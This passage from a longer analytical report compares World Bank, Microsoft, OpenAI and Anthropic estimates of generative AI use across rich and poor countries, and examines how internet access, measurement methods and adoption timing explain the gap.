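The World Bank has returned to the subject twice in 2026, without newer traffic figures. In May, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) acknowledged in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that rich countries use more AI partly because more people there are online, but stressed that use per internet user is also much higher. They estimated that high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in May 2025 as low-income countries, 8 times as many as lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as many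 as upper-middle-income countries. The ratios for April 2025 in the table above are about 23, 5 and 4. The largest ratio is unlikely to have doubled in a month, so the two calculations probably group or average countries differently. Both show more use per internet user in richer countries, but the size of the gap evidently depends on such choices.

In August the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) repeated the shares for April 2025 and warned that the benefits of AI could stay concentrated in richer countries, at least at first. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists the same Semrush extraction from June 2025 as the source. The best-known figures for this view therefore date from April 2025, and chatbots have changed a lot since then.

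According to the same World Bank report, more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries. The rate of use there could still be low. More than three-quarters of the world's internet users live outside high-income countries, according to Liu and colleagues' figures, so even a small share of them is a large number of people.

### What might hold back people online

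Liu and colleagues suggest that in lower-middle-income countries, cost and poor connections keep some internet users from using chatbots, while others have not heard of them, see little relevance in them or don't come across them at work or school. More generally, they point to differences in industries and jobs, and in people's experience with digital technology. These explanations are informed guesses, because the traffic data contain nothing about why people did not visit.

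Proponents of this view emphasize language and culture. A chatbot that handles the local language badly, or fits poorly with local norms, may attract few people even where most are online. As evidence, they note that the French chatbot Le Chat draws 69% of its traffic from Europe and that several Chinese tools have more than 90% of their users in China. These figures show that people often choose a local product when one exists, but not whether a local product would attract people who use no AI.

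DeepSeek, which arrived in early 2025 as a cheaper alternative, offers a partial test. Liu and colleagues see its wide reach as a sign that such tools can change where people use AI. In April 2025, 44% of its traffic came from high-income countries, 40% from upper-middle-income countries and 16% from lower-middle-income countries. China alone accounted for 20% of the total. Without China, the split is about 55%, 25% and 20%, close to ChatGPT's 59%, 22% and 19%. In its first few months, then, DeepSeek had done little outside China to shift use towards poorer countries.

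Liu and colleagues recommend policies on infrastructure, skills and local adaptation, which makes sense because many explanations for low use remain open. Their list of explanations includes barriers to access, although low use among people online is often taken as a sign of weak demand.

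## The view that poorer countries are later, not blocked

New technologies usually reach rich countries first, so a large gap in AI use today need not last. On this view, people in poor countries are at an earlier point on the same path, and the growth of AI use matters more than its current level.

Generative AI has spread so quickly in the leading countries that even a short delay produces a large gap in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, working-age Americans adopted it faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet at the same point after each technology's first mass-market product. If use in the leading country rises by six percentage points a year, a country two years behind will trail by about twelve points.

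In OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), a published discussion, the Harvard economist David Deming argued that once a product reaches a tenth of the world's population, gaps between groups are unlikely to last forever, because they must disappear if everyone ends up using it. But reaching 10% doesn't guarantee that everyone will. Nearly all the remaining growth could still come from countries that are already ahead, and about 2 billion people cannot start using it until they get online.

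### ChatGPT is growing fastest where few people use it

Deming was discussing *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and at universities. The study tracked the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it, and found faster growth in lower-income countries. OpenAI reported in its summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

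OpenAI does not specify in the summary whether it measured growth in users, users per head or users per internet user. The World Bank's traffic estimates imply that the share of internet users on ChatGPT grew by about 160% in low-income countries in the year to April 2025, nearly four times the 41% growth in high-income countries. Measuring users or users per head instead would change the comparison only slightly, because ITU put the growth of internet use in low-income countries at just 8.5% a year.

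The two sources therefore roughly agree on growth in the poorest countries, although people usually cite them to support opposite conclusions. In the World Bank's estimates, 160% growth in the poorest countries added less than half a percentage point, while 41% growth in high-income countries added seven.

OpenAI's data and the World Bank's estimates agree less about middle-income countries. ChatGPT use grew particularly strongly in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000, according to eDiscovery Today's summary of the study, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). In the World Bank's estimates, the share of internet users on ChatGPT grew no faster in either middle-income group than in high-income countries. OpenAI can count its own users directly, so its data are the better guide to ChatGPT's growth. But countries in the $10,000 to $40,000 range are far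 richer than Pakistan or Zambia, so strong growth there is weak evidence that the poorest countries will follow.

Newer data show the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) uses Signals, the company's public dataset on ChatGPT use. It reports that since July 2023 the number of weekly users had grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries with a low score on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

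OpenAI measured each region against its own starting point and did not publish the levels. If one region goes from 1 user per 1,000 people to 20 while another goes from 50 to 250, the first has grown twentyfold and the second fivefold, but the gap between them has widened from 49 users per 1,000 people to 230.

In August 2026, OpenAI went further and said in *From asking to doing* (2026) that "the adoption gap is closing" because countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania were catching up. Its published evidence is a map of how countries' rankings by messages per person changed between the first and second quarters of 2026. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most.

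A country can climb the rankings while falling further behind the leaders. If it goes from two messages per person to four, it overtakes a country that stays at three, but its gap with the leader still widens if the leader goes from 20 to 30. Messages per person can also rise without any new users, and a single quarter is a short time. Uruguay is a high-income country, so its rise isn't evidence about poor ones. The map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, also gives only each country's rank.

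The gender gap among ChatGPT users is a better precedent for the view that early gaps close. Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, closing a gap that had looked like a difference in interest. But men and women in the same country mostly share the same networks, prices and languages, unlike people in different countries. The gap has lasted longest in countries where getting online is difficult, especially for women. In OpenAI's 2026 data, use was still most concentrated among people with masculine names in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

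### Claude use has not evened out between countries

Data from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, are less encouraging. Anthropic compares each country's use of Claude with the level expected from its population. In September 2025, it found that use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada, but 0.36 times in Indonesia, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. Countries with 1% higher GDP per person had 0.7% higher use on this measure, so a country with twice the GDP per person would be expected to have about 62% higher use.

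A link between income and AI use at one date is compatible with all three views, so the change over time is more useful. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that use remained uneven between countries, while the differences between US states were shrinking fast enough to disappear in two to five years if the trend continued. The states have similar networks and prices and a common language, so a state that starts late can catch up quickly. If poorer countries were merely late, one would expect at least some narrowing between countries too.

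The two reports are only four months apart, however, and Claude use is an imperfect guide to ordinary chatbot use. In countries where few people use Claude, a larger share of its use is for programming. It could remain a tool for a small group of professionals in Nigeria even if students there took up ChatGPT or DeepSeek in large numbers.

### How a gap can widen while poorer countries catch up

Microsoft's estimates are a broader test because they cover all the main chatbots. The figures below for the first three periods come from Microsoft's May 2026 report. Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from the company's September release, as covered in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

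| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and in percentage points it is. But the gap would also widen for a time if the South were on the same path as the North, only later. Use of a new technology tends to follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. The table below shows two hypothetical countries that both end up with 80% of people using AI, one two years behind the other.

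| Year | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 5% | 12 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 41% | 17% | 24 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 65% | 41% | 24 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 76% | 65% | 11 | 1.2 |

The follower is held back only by its late start, yet its gap with the leader doubles before it shrinks. The ratio of the leader's use to the follower's falls throughout. A falling ratio is therefore the earlier sign of catching up, and it has not appeared in Microsoft's data. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, AI use grew by about 24% in the South and about 26% in the North. The ratio fell slightly in the latest quarter, but rounding could account for the whole fall.

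If the South were simply later than the North on the standard S-curve, the odds of using AI (users divided by non-users) would grow at the same rate in both regions. The North's odds rose by 36%, from 0.297 to 0.404. The same rise in the South's odds would have taken AI use there from 13.1% to 17.0%, but it reached only 16.2%. This calculation assumes that everyone eventually uses AI. If use can never exceed each region's current internet penetration, the expected figure is 16.8%, which is still above the actual level.

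The shortfall is less than one point, and Microsoft's figures are too imprecise for that to rule out a pure delay. The figures fit slightly better with the explanation that AI use in the South is on the same timetable but will level off at a little over half the Northern rate. In that case, the ratio would stay near 1.8 permanently and the gap would keep growing until both regions levelled off.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. At the North's recent pace, the 12.6-point gap equals nearly two and a half years of growth, so if the South were only late, it would reach the North's current level in late 2028. At its own recent pace of adding users, the South would take until about the end of 2030.

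### Why the ChatGPT and Microsoft data differ

ChatGPT use is growing faster in poorer countries, while Microsoft's North–South ratio stays flat. One reason is that the poorest countries barely affect the Global South average, which depends mainly on large middle-income countries. AI use could double in Malawi and Chad without visibly changing that average. ChatGPT's growth can also differ from that of AI as a whole. By Microsoft's estimate, DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia in late 2025, so many people there could start using AI without appearing in OpenAI's data. Microsoft also estimates phone use from computer use, so it could miss a surge among people who own only a phone.

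In Microsoft's country figures, some countries appear to be catching up, though not the poorest. The ten countries where AI use rose by the most percentage points in the second half of 2025 were all high-income. The 15 economies where it has grown fastest in percentage terms since June 2025 include South Korea and Japan, but also Thailand, Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Cambodia. None of the 15 is a low-income country or in sub-Saharan Africa, although Microsoft's pooling of small countries there could hide some fast growers.

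Thailand and Uzbekistan, where most people were online but few used AI, best support the view that low use is a stage. By early 2026 AI use had risen by 36% in Thailand and 26% in Uzbekistan in less than a year, compared with 18% worldwide. The Thai news agency InfoQuest reported in September 2026 that Thailand had gained another point in the second quarter, reaching 13.4%. OpenAI's data support the finding for Central Asia, as Uzbek and Kazakh were among the three languages whose share of ChatGPT users had grown the most since 2023.

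Microsoft attributes much of Asia's growth in AI use to chatbots that handle local languages better. If that is right, these countries started late partly because they lacked chatbots that worked well in their languages, a barrier that has since come down. Countries that still lack such chatbots cannot then expect the same growth simply by waiting.

### Most new AI users were already online

AI use in the Global South grew by about a quarter in a little over a year, while internet use grew much more slowly. If AI spread mainly because people got online, the two should grow at similar rates. Many of the new AI users were therefore probably online already.

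ITU's 2026 edition puts the number of people online at 6.1 billion in 2025 and 6.3 billion in 2026, a rise of about 3%. The rise in the South was probably closer to 5%, because most people in the North were already online. Microsoft's averages imply that about four in five working-age people live in the South, which suggests roughly 4.4 billion internet users there. If all 200 million new users were in the South, they would increase that number by about 5%.

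In the South, the number of AI users per 100 working-age people rose by 3.1, from 13.1 to 16.2. The table shows how much of that rise new internet users could account for, starting from 65.7 people online per 100.

| Growth in internet users | Newcomers per 100 people | Share of newcomers who must use AI to explain the whole rise | Part of the rise explained if newcomers use AI at the average rate |
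|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0 | Over 100% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.3 | 94% | 25% |
| 8.5% | 5.6 | 56% | 41% |

At 5% growth in internet use, newcomers could account for all of the rise only if nearly all of them took up AI within months of getting online. If they took it up at the average rate for internet users in the South, about 24%, they would account for a quarter of the rise. Even if internet use across the whole South had grown as fast as ITU's 8.5% for low-income countries, people already online would account for more than half of the rise.

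The comparison has several weaknesses. Microsoft's first figure covers half a year and its last covers a quarter, while ITU publishes annual estimates. ITU rounds its totals to the nearest 100 million, so the true increase could be from 100 to 300 million. The two sources also cover different age groups. These problems probably don't overturn the result, since even an increase of 300 million would mean growth of about 7% in the South, which is still within the table's range.

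Most of the new users already had an internet connection a year earlier but did not use AI, so getting more people online was not the main source of recent growth in AI use. Other kinds of access, such as free chatbots or cheaper data, may have improved for them, and people without internet access still cannot use AI.

With 5% more people online, the share of internet users in the South who use AI must have risen by about 18%, so the view that use stays low among people online also needs some adjustment. But the share in the North rose by about a quarter, because AI use there grew by 26% while hardly anyone new came online. By this rough calculation, the Northern share went from about 1.27 times the Southern share to 1.36 times.

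AI use among internet users in poorer countries is clearly still rising, but it is not yet catching up with use in richer countries. This does not fit easily with the view that poorer countries are simply later. Part of the reason may be that each year's new internet users use AI less, which lowers the average.

The regional result may also not apply to the least connected countries, because most people in the South are online, while only 32% of people in low-income countries are. If all of that 32% used AI and nobody else came online, total use would level off at 32%, barely above the North's current 28.8%. Growth among people already online can continue for years in these countries, but the North's use is rising too, so catching up will also require many more people to get online.

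## Why estimates for people online disagree

Microsoft and the World Bank both divide the number of AI users by ITU's figures for internet use, so most of their disagreement must come from how they count AI users. Each method has errors that matter most in countries where people are poor and rely on phones. These errors mostly raise Microsoft's estimates and lower the World Bank's.

### How big the conflict is

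AI use per head equals internet penetration multiplied by the connected AI share. The gap between a rich group and a poor one is therefore also a product:

ratio of AI use per head = (ratio of penetration) × (ratio of connected AI shares)

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which shows how much of the gap each factor accounts for. Suppose one country has eight times the AI use of another, with twice the internet penetration and four times the connected AI share. An eightfold gap is three doublings, and penetration accounts for one of them, or a third of the gap.

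Liu and colleagues found that 24.28% of internet users in high-income countries and 0.68% in low-income countries used ChatGPT, a ratio of 35.7. According to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), penetration was 94% and 23% in the two groups, a ratio of 4.1. Connectivity's share of the gap is then:

ln 4.09 / (ln 4.09 + ln 35.7) = 1.41 / (1.41 + 3.58) = 28%

The other 72% comes from differences among people who are already online. The result varies slightly with the edition of ITU's figures. With the same ChatGPT shares, the 2024 edition gives 26% and the 2026 edition gives 23%.

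Misra and colleagues found that 9% of working-age people used AI in the 15 least connected economies, compared with 17% across all 111 economies. Among people online, the rate was 23% in the 15 economies and 20% in the others. In logarithms, the whole gap is ln(17/9), or 0.64, and the part among people online is ln(20/23), or −0.14. Connectivity therefore accounts for 0.78, which is 122% of the gap. A share above 100% means that AI use would be higher in the 15 economies than in the others if internet penetration were equal.

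The table adds two more comparisons from Microsoft's data. The one with the United States uses simple averages for the 15 economies.

| Comparison | Ratio of AI use per head | Ratio among people online | Connectivity's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank: high-income and low-income countries | 146 | 35.7 | 28% |
| Microsoft: all 111 economies and the 15 least connected | 1.9 | 0.9 | 122% |
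| Microsoft: United States and the 15 least connected | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75% |
| Microsoft: Global North and Global South, early 2026 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 54% |

The 28% and the 122% describe different groups of countries. The World Bank compares the poorest countries with the richest, while Misra and colleagues compare poorly connected countries with all other countries. Most of their 15 economies are also not among the world's poorest. Only The Gambia, Lesotho and Rwanda have a GDP per person below $1,100, roughly the World Bank's threshold for low-income countries.

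The estimates disagree partly because they compare different places. When only people online are counted, Microsoft's data show that a quarter of the gap in AI use with the United States remains, as does almost half of the gap between the Global North and South.

These shares do not predict how much AI use would rise with better connectivity. On the World Bank's figures, increasing internet penetration in low-income countries from 23% to 94% would raise ChatGPT use from 0.16% of the population to 0.64%, compared with about 23% in high-income countries. Connectivity accounts for 28% of the gap in use when the gap is measured in logs, but equalizing penetration would close only 2% of it in percentage points.

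The remaining disagreement is over how many AI users there are, and it grows as countries get poorer. The World Bank and Microsoft figures are close in rich countries. In lower-middle-income countries, the World Bank estimates that 4.7% of internet users use ChatGPT, while Microsoft's connected AI share is 14% in Bangladesh, 20% in India and 33% in Pakistan. Microsoft's figures for The Gambia, Lesotho and Rwanda average 19%, nearly 30 times the World Bank's 0.7% for low-income countries.

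India has close to a billion people aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's AI User Share of 14% implies about 140 million AI users there. Liu and colleagues estimated only about 100 million ChatGPT users in all lower-middle-income countries, including India. Use of other chatbots is too low in Semrush's data to explain the difference.

### How Microsoft counts people without computers

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes Microsoft's figures as "modeled estimates, not survey data". In a country with few computers, the estimates depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

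One problem is that the device factor can never fall below 0.1. Misra and colleagues do not publish the device counts behind it, so the table uses assumed values of 0.02 devices per working-age person for the lowest country and exactly one for the 90th percentile.

| Devices per person | Device factor | Factor relative to devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.0 times |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.6 times |
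| 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.7 times |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.2 times |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | Equal |

The floor hardly affects estimates for rich countries but can multiply the estimate for a poor one. It has some justification, because a computer in a school or internet café may serve several people, and a count of devices would miss most of them. But Misra and colleagues did not measure how many people share a computer.

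A bigger problem is that the method uses data from computer users to estimate AI use among people who only have phones. This is a modest extrapolation in Germany, where most adults use a computer at work or home. In Zambia, computer users are more likely to be students, officials and office workers, who have more reasons than most to use a chatbot. The method assumes that market traders and farmers who browse on a phone have the same habits.

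This can matter a lot. The hypothetical country used earlier to explain Microsoft's method, for example, has only 0.15 devices per person but a device factor of 0.2.

| Assumption | Connected AI share |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's method | 29% |
| AI use on phones is half what the method assumes | 20% |
| The device factor equals actual devices per person | 22% |
| Both changes | 15% |

Neither change is extreme, but together they halve the estimate. They would matter much less in a country with one computer per adult, where the floor has no effect and most phone users also appear in the Windows data.

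Some of Microsoft's other choices also narrow the gap between rich and poor countries:

- The 90-minute threshold removes people who barely use their computers before the researchers calculate the AI rate, but the device count includes every active machine. The rate among regular users therefore also applies to machines that people seldom touch, which are probably more common where computers are old or shared.
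- Where few Windows users share their data, Misra and colleagues move the country's rate towards the global average. This happens mostly in Europe, where AI use is high, so it tends to lower estimates for rich countries.

The limit on the mobile ratio works in the opposite direction. Suppose the regional average is 2, which puts the limit at 3.6. The method keeps a country's ratio if it is 3.5 but replaces a ratio of 3.7 with 2. If 3% of working-age people in both countries use AI on a computer, the estimated share using it on a phone is 10.5% in the first country and 6% in the second, even though people in the second rely more on phones. The method may therefore miss many AI users in the most phone-dependent countries.

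AI User Share counts a single visit to one of 19 AI services during the period the same as daily use, according to Our World in Data, so a high share can include many people who tried a chatbot and left. This does not explain the conflict with the World Bank, because Semrush also counts a person who visits ChatGPT once in a month.

Microsoft's later reports list internet penetration among the adjustments to its estimates. If the company now scales the estimates by penetration, dividing them by penetration to get the connected AI share would partly undo that adjustment, and the share would be less informative about people online than it appears. This concern does not apply to the figures in the technical paper.

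The model does not automatically produce high figures for poor countries. Cambodia and Côte d'Ivoire have almost the same GDP per person, about $2,500, but Microsoft's connected AI share is 8% in Cambodia and 26% in Côte d'Ivoire. The Windows data for the two countries must differ.

Sri Lanka's high search interest in ChatGPT, despite a connected AI share of only 12%, is weak evidence that Microsoft's estimates can also be too low. The Google Trends link in the technical paper covers a single day and the incomplete search term "chatgp". A day's searches can reflect a news story or a school assignment, so they can't confirm or refute the telemetry. If the searches do reflect regular use, much of it probably happens on phones.

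### One regional estimate, several national results

Dividing one of Microsoft's pooled regional estimates of AI use by each country's internet penetration produces figures that look like national findings, but they differ between countries only because internet penetration differs.

| Economy | Regional AI User Share | Implied internet penetration | Connected AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 6.37% | 10% | 66% |
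| Burundi | 6.37% | 12% | 55% |
| Tanzania | 6.37% | 28% | 23% |
| Burkina Faso | 8.71% | 18% | 48% |
| Nigeria | 8.71% | 39% | 22% |
| Ghana | 8.71% | 69% | 13% |

Uganda appears to have almost three times Tanzania's rate of AI use among people online, entirely because their internet penetration figures differ. Ghana and Burkina Faso differ by even more for the same reason. Among countries that differ only in these figures, the least connected necessarily gets the highest rate of AI use among people online, which is the pattern the access view predicts.

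Uganda's 66% also depends heavily on the internet penetration rate used. If penetration there were 27%, the average for low-income countries in ITU's 2024 edition, the same calculation would give 24%. An outdated or mistaken penetration rate can distort the result as much as a poor estimate of AI users can.

The average for the 15 least connected economies excludes all these countries, so Uganda's absurd figure does not discredit it, but the exclusion leaves only a handful of low-income countries as evidence. Chad's 51% and Malawi's 46% in the country table reflect the internet statistics, so they are not evidence of latent demand.

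### Zambia and Pakistan with different denominators

Even where Microsoft has its own national estimate, the figures for AI use and internet use still cover different age groups. This mismatch can have a large effect in a population as young as Zambia's.

Zambia's AI User Share is 11.73% and its implied penetration is 34.4%. Suppose that 55% of Zambians are aged 15 to 64. The correct denominator is the share of that group who are online, which depends on how many children and older people use the internet:

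working-age penetration = 34.4% / (0.55 + 0.45 × *k*)

Here *k* is the rate of internet use among children and older people, relative to working-age adults.

| Internet use among children and older people | Working-age adults online | Zambia's connected AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as working-age adults (*k* = 1) | 34% | 34% |
| Half as high | 44% | 26% |
| A quarter as high | 52% | 23% |
| None | 63% | 19% |

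A value between a quarter and a half seems reasonable for a country where many people outside working age are small children. Zambia's connected AI share then falls from 34% to about 25%. The same correction would lower the US figure only from 28.0% to 26.3%, even if every working-age American were online. Zambia's lead over the United States therefore probably comes from the age mismatch.

Misra and colleagues note that internet statistics often use different age ranges, such as people aged 15 and over. If Zambia's internet rate covered only that group, it would need almost no correction. It would be safest to use the working-age rate from each national survey, where one exists.

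Pakistan's estimate is more sensitive to the internet penetration rate. Microsoft's connected AI share of 33% is based on an AI User Share of 9.65% and an implied penetration of 28.8%. The connected AI share would fall to the United States' level if penetration were only 34%, and to the 20% average for better-connected economies if it were 48%.

Changes of that size are plausible, since ITU's average for low-income countries went from 23% to 32% between its last two editions. If Pakistan's rate rose by the same proportion, it would reach 40%, and the share of connected people who use AI would fall to 24%. Correcting for age would lower that share further, to 19% if 60% of Pakistanis are of working age and everyone else is half as likely to be online.

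Pakistan has about a third of the combined population of the 15 least connected economies. If Misra and colleagues weighted their 23% average by population, raising the estimate of Pakistan's internet penetration from 29% to 40% would lower that average to about 20% and eliminate the lead over the other economies.

Without Pakistan, Zambia and Papua New Guinea, the simple average for AI use among people online is 19% in the remaining 12 poorly connected economies and 23% in the better-connected ones. The first rate is still about four-fifths of the second. Uncertainty about the three countries cannot bring Microsoft's finding into line with the World Bank's, but it can affect whether Microsoft's data show higher or lower use among people online in poorly connected economies than elsewhere.

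Old internet data may inflate Microsoft's figures further. ITU reported that internet use in the countries the United Nations classes as least developed grew by 7.4% in 2025. At that pace, using an internet penetration rate two years older than the AI data would make the estimated share of internet users who use AI about 15% too high. In rich countries, where penetration has stopped growing, the same lag makes almost no difference.

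### AI use that website traffic misses

The World Bank's figures avoid the mismatch between age groups and do not rely on Windows. But they draw on Semrush data, which cover websites best, and many people in poor countries use their phones for everything they do online. Semrush's mobile data include browser visits, but they include app use only "where Semrush observes them", as Liu and colleagues put it. People who use ChatGPT only through its app may therefore not be counted.

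Missing app users do not by themselves create a false gap, because Semrush also misses them in rich countries. What matters is how much larger the missing share is in poor ones:

corrected gap = 35.7 × (share of users observed in low-income countries) / (share observed in high-income countries)

| Users missed in high-income countries | Users missed in low-income countries | Corrected gap among people online |
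|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36 to 1 |
| 30% | 50% | 25 to 1 |
| 30% | 80% | 10 to 1 |
| 30% | 90% | 5 to 1 |
| 30% | 98% | Equal |

The gap would disappear only if Semrush missed almost all users in low-income countries. It is more plausible that it misses four in five, and that would still leave a tenfold difference.

The worldwide total is a partial check on Semrush's estimates. Semrush counted 555 million ChatGPT users in April 2025, while the technical paper by Misra and colleagues cites 400 million in February. The figures cover different months and are probably based on different definitions of a user, but they give no sign that Semrush misses most ChatGPT users worldwide. The check is little help in judging the estimate for the poorest countries, because if they had 7 million users instead of the estimated 0.7 million, the world total would rise by only about 1%.

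Low-income countries have so few ChatGPT users that their use would be hard to measure even without a bias towards websites. There are about 25 such countries, so 0.7 million users comes to fewer than 30,000 per country on average. If Semrush's panel included one in every 1,000 internet users, it would contain fewer than 30 ChatGPT users in a typical low-income country. Semrush keeps its actual panel sizes secret, and they could be smaller. Averaging across countries would partly cancel out chance errors, but it would not correct for a panel made up mostly of computer users, which would miss phone users across many countries.

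Liu and colleagues had usable growth figures for Google visits in 164 countries but for ChatGPT users in only 148. Some of the missing countries may have had falling numbers, which their ChatGPT formula does not work for, and others may have had too little data. The quality of the ChatGPT estimates clearly varies by country.

Liu and colleagues report that their earlier study compared Semrush's figures with app downloads, other traffic datasets and Google searches, and found similar levels and trends. If people used ChatGPT's app in completely different countries from its website, the comparison with downloads should have revealed it. This check is weaker for Chad, where every source has little data, than for India or Brazil.

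Counting devices instead of people probably also exaggerates the gap, because phone sharing is likely to be common in the poorest countries. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on ITU's latest figures, put phone ownership among people aged ten and over at 57% in low-income countries, against more than 95% in high-income ones. Some people who don't own a phone must be going online with someone else's. The gap in visits per internet user, 23 to 1, avoids this problem but also reflects how often each person uses ChatGPT.

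Counting only ChatGPT users has a limited effect on the estimate. ChatGPT receives 77% of visits, so if visits per person were the same for each tool, including the others would raise the number of users by only 30%, even if none of their users also used ChatGPT. DeepSeek, the second most visited tool, had about 6% as many visits as ChatGPT in lower-middle-income countries and 5% as many in high-income countries. In upper-middle-income countries it had 12% as many, largely because of China, where Semrush's coverage is weak and people mostly use domestic chatbots.

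Those comparisons also rely on Semrush, so they could understate the popularity of a chatbot that people reach mainly through an app. DeepSeek might be one, since Microsoft found unusually high use of it in Africa. But even if other tools had as many users in low-income countries as ChatGPT, and none of those people also used ChatGPT, the share would only double, from 0.7% to 1.4%.

Neither dataset properly counts the use of AI inside other products. A person who reads an AI-generated answer in a search engine, or asks a phone's built-in assistant a question, may never visit a chatbot's website. Embedded AI could be especially important for people who rarely install new apps. Counting it could also inflate the number of users by including people who never chose to use AI, so the total would be a slightly different measure of demand.

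Virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, cause smaller errors. They can make visits from a country where ChatGPT is blocked appear to come from a country with many VPN servers. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter mostly for small or offshore economies. Misra and colleagues doubt some of the World Bank's earlier rankings of visits per internet user, which put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis near the top. A few heavy users or misplaced visits can change the ranking of such a small population, but they hardly affect an average for all high-income countries.

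### What range survives

Correcting the two datasets brings them much closer for lower-middle-income countries. The ranges below are rough judgements for early to mid-2025, not statistical margins of error.

Microsoft's estimates put AI use in the 15 least connected economies at a simple average of 21% of people online. A moderate age correction lowers the average to about 17%. If the device floor and the reliance on computer users inflate the result as much as they do in the hypothetical country, the average falls to about 9%.

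The World Bank's estimate for lower-middle-income countries rises from 4.7% to 6% with a generous allowance for other chatbots, and to 18% if Semrush also misses two-thirds of users. The estimates do not cover exactly the same countries, but their adjusted ranges overlap almost completely.

| | Microsoft, adjusted | World Bank, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly connected or lower-middle-income countries | 9–17% | 6–18% |
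| Low-income countries | 8–15% | 1–9% |

In the poorest countries, the Microsoft and World Bank ranges barely overlap. The Microsoft range starts from the average for The Gambia, Lesotho and Rwanda and applies similar corrections. The upper end of the World Bank range assumes that Semrush misses nine in ten users. An estimate of 1% of internet users is right only if Semrush counts nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT on a phone, and 15% is right only if three small countries are representative of hundreds of millions of people elsewhere. The share is more likely to be between 3% and 10%, but the evidence is too poor to choose a number within that range.

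A reasonable estimate is that about 30% of people online in high-income countries used AI. This is close to Microsoft's estimates for the United States and Germany, and to the World Bank's 24% after adjusting for other chatbots. People online in high-income countries were therefore probably two to three times as likely to use AI as those in poorly connected lower-middle-income countries, and three to ten times as likely as those in low-income countries.

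With these ranges, connectivity would account for roughly 40% to 55% of the gap between rich countries and the 15 least connected economies, and about a third to a little over half of the gap between rich and low-income countries. The World Bank's 28% is probably too low because the traffic data miss phone users. Microsoft's 122% is too high for the gap between rich and poor countries, mainly because of the comparison group and the denominators.

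The dispute is over how many people use AI only on a phone, so more data from website traffic or Windows telemetry would not narrow the ranges much. Household surveys can count these people directly, and can also use the same age group for AI users and internet users.

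## Whether people now offline would use AI once connected

Even an exact connected AI share would describe only the people who are already online. The gain from wider access depends on what newcomers do:

additional AI users = people newly connected × share of newcomers who use AI

Suppose a country has 10 million adults and 3 million of them are online. If 25% of those online use AI, the country has 750,000 AI users, or 7.5% of adults. The table shows how these figures would change if another 3 million adults got online.

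| Newcomers' rate of AI use | New AI users | AI users as a share of adults | Connected AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to today's users (25%) | 750,000 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Half (12.5%) | 375,000 | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| A tenth (2.5%) | 75,000 | 8.3% | 13.8% |

Suppose wider access doubles the number of people online. The number of AI users also doubles if newcomers use AI at the same rate as people already online, but grows by only a tenth if they use it at a tenth of that rate. The share of internet users who use AI falls whenever newcomers use it less than existing internet users do, even if nobody stops using it. A falling share can therefore result from successful investment in access.

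### Who is still offline

In low-income countries, internet users are younger and more urban than non-users, according to ITU figures. In Kenya, internet access doubled between 2018 and 2022 and the gap between men and women narrowed, but Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic*, which draws on a nationally representative household survey, found that gaps by income, education and location persisted.

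Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025), based on 53,444 interviews in 39 African countries, found that 31% of adults used the internet daily. Fewer than half owned a smartphone, and 18% owned a computer. Computer owners were more often male, urban, young, wealthy and well educated.

India's new internet users are more likely to live in rural areas than its earlier users. About 579 million Indians, or 38% of the population, were not active internet users in 2025, according to Business Today's *India's internet user base tops 950 million* (2026). Rural areas had 548 million of the 958 million active users, and the rural user base was growing nearly four times as fast as the urban one. At those rates, more than four in five new users are rural.

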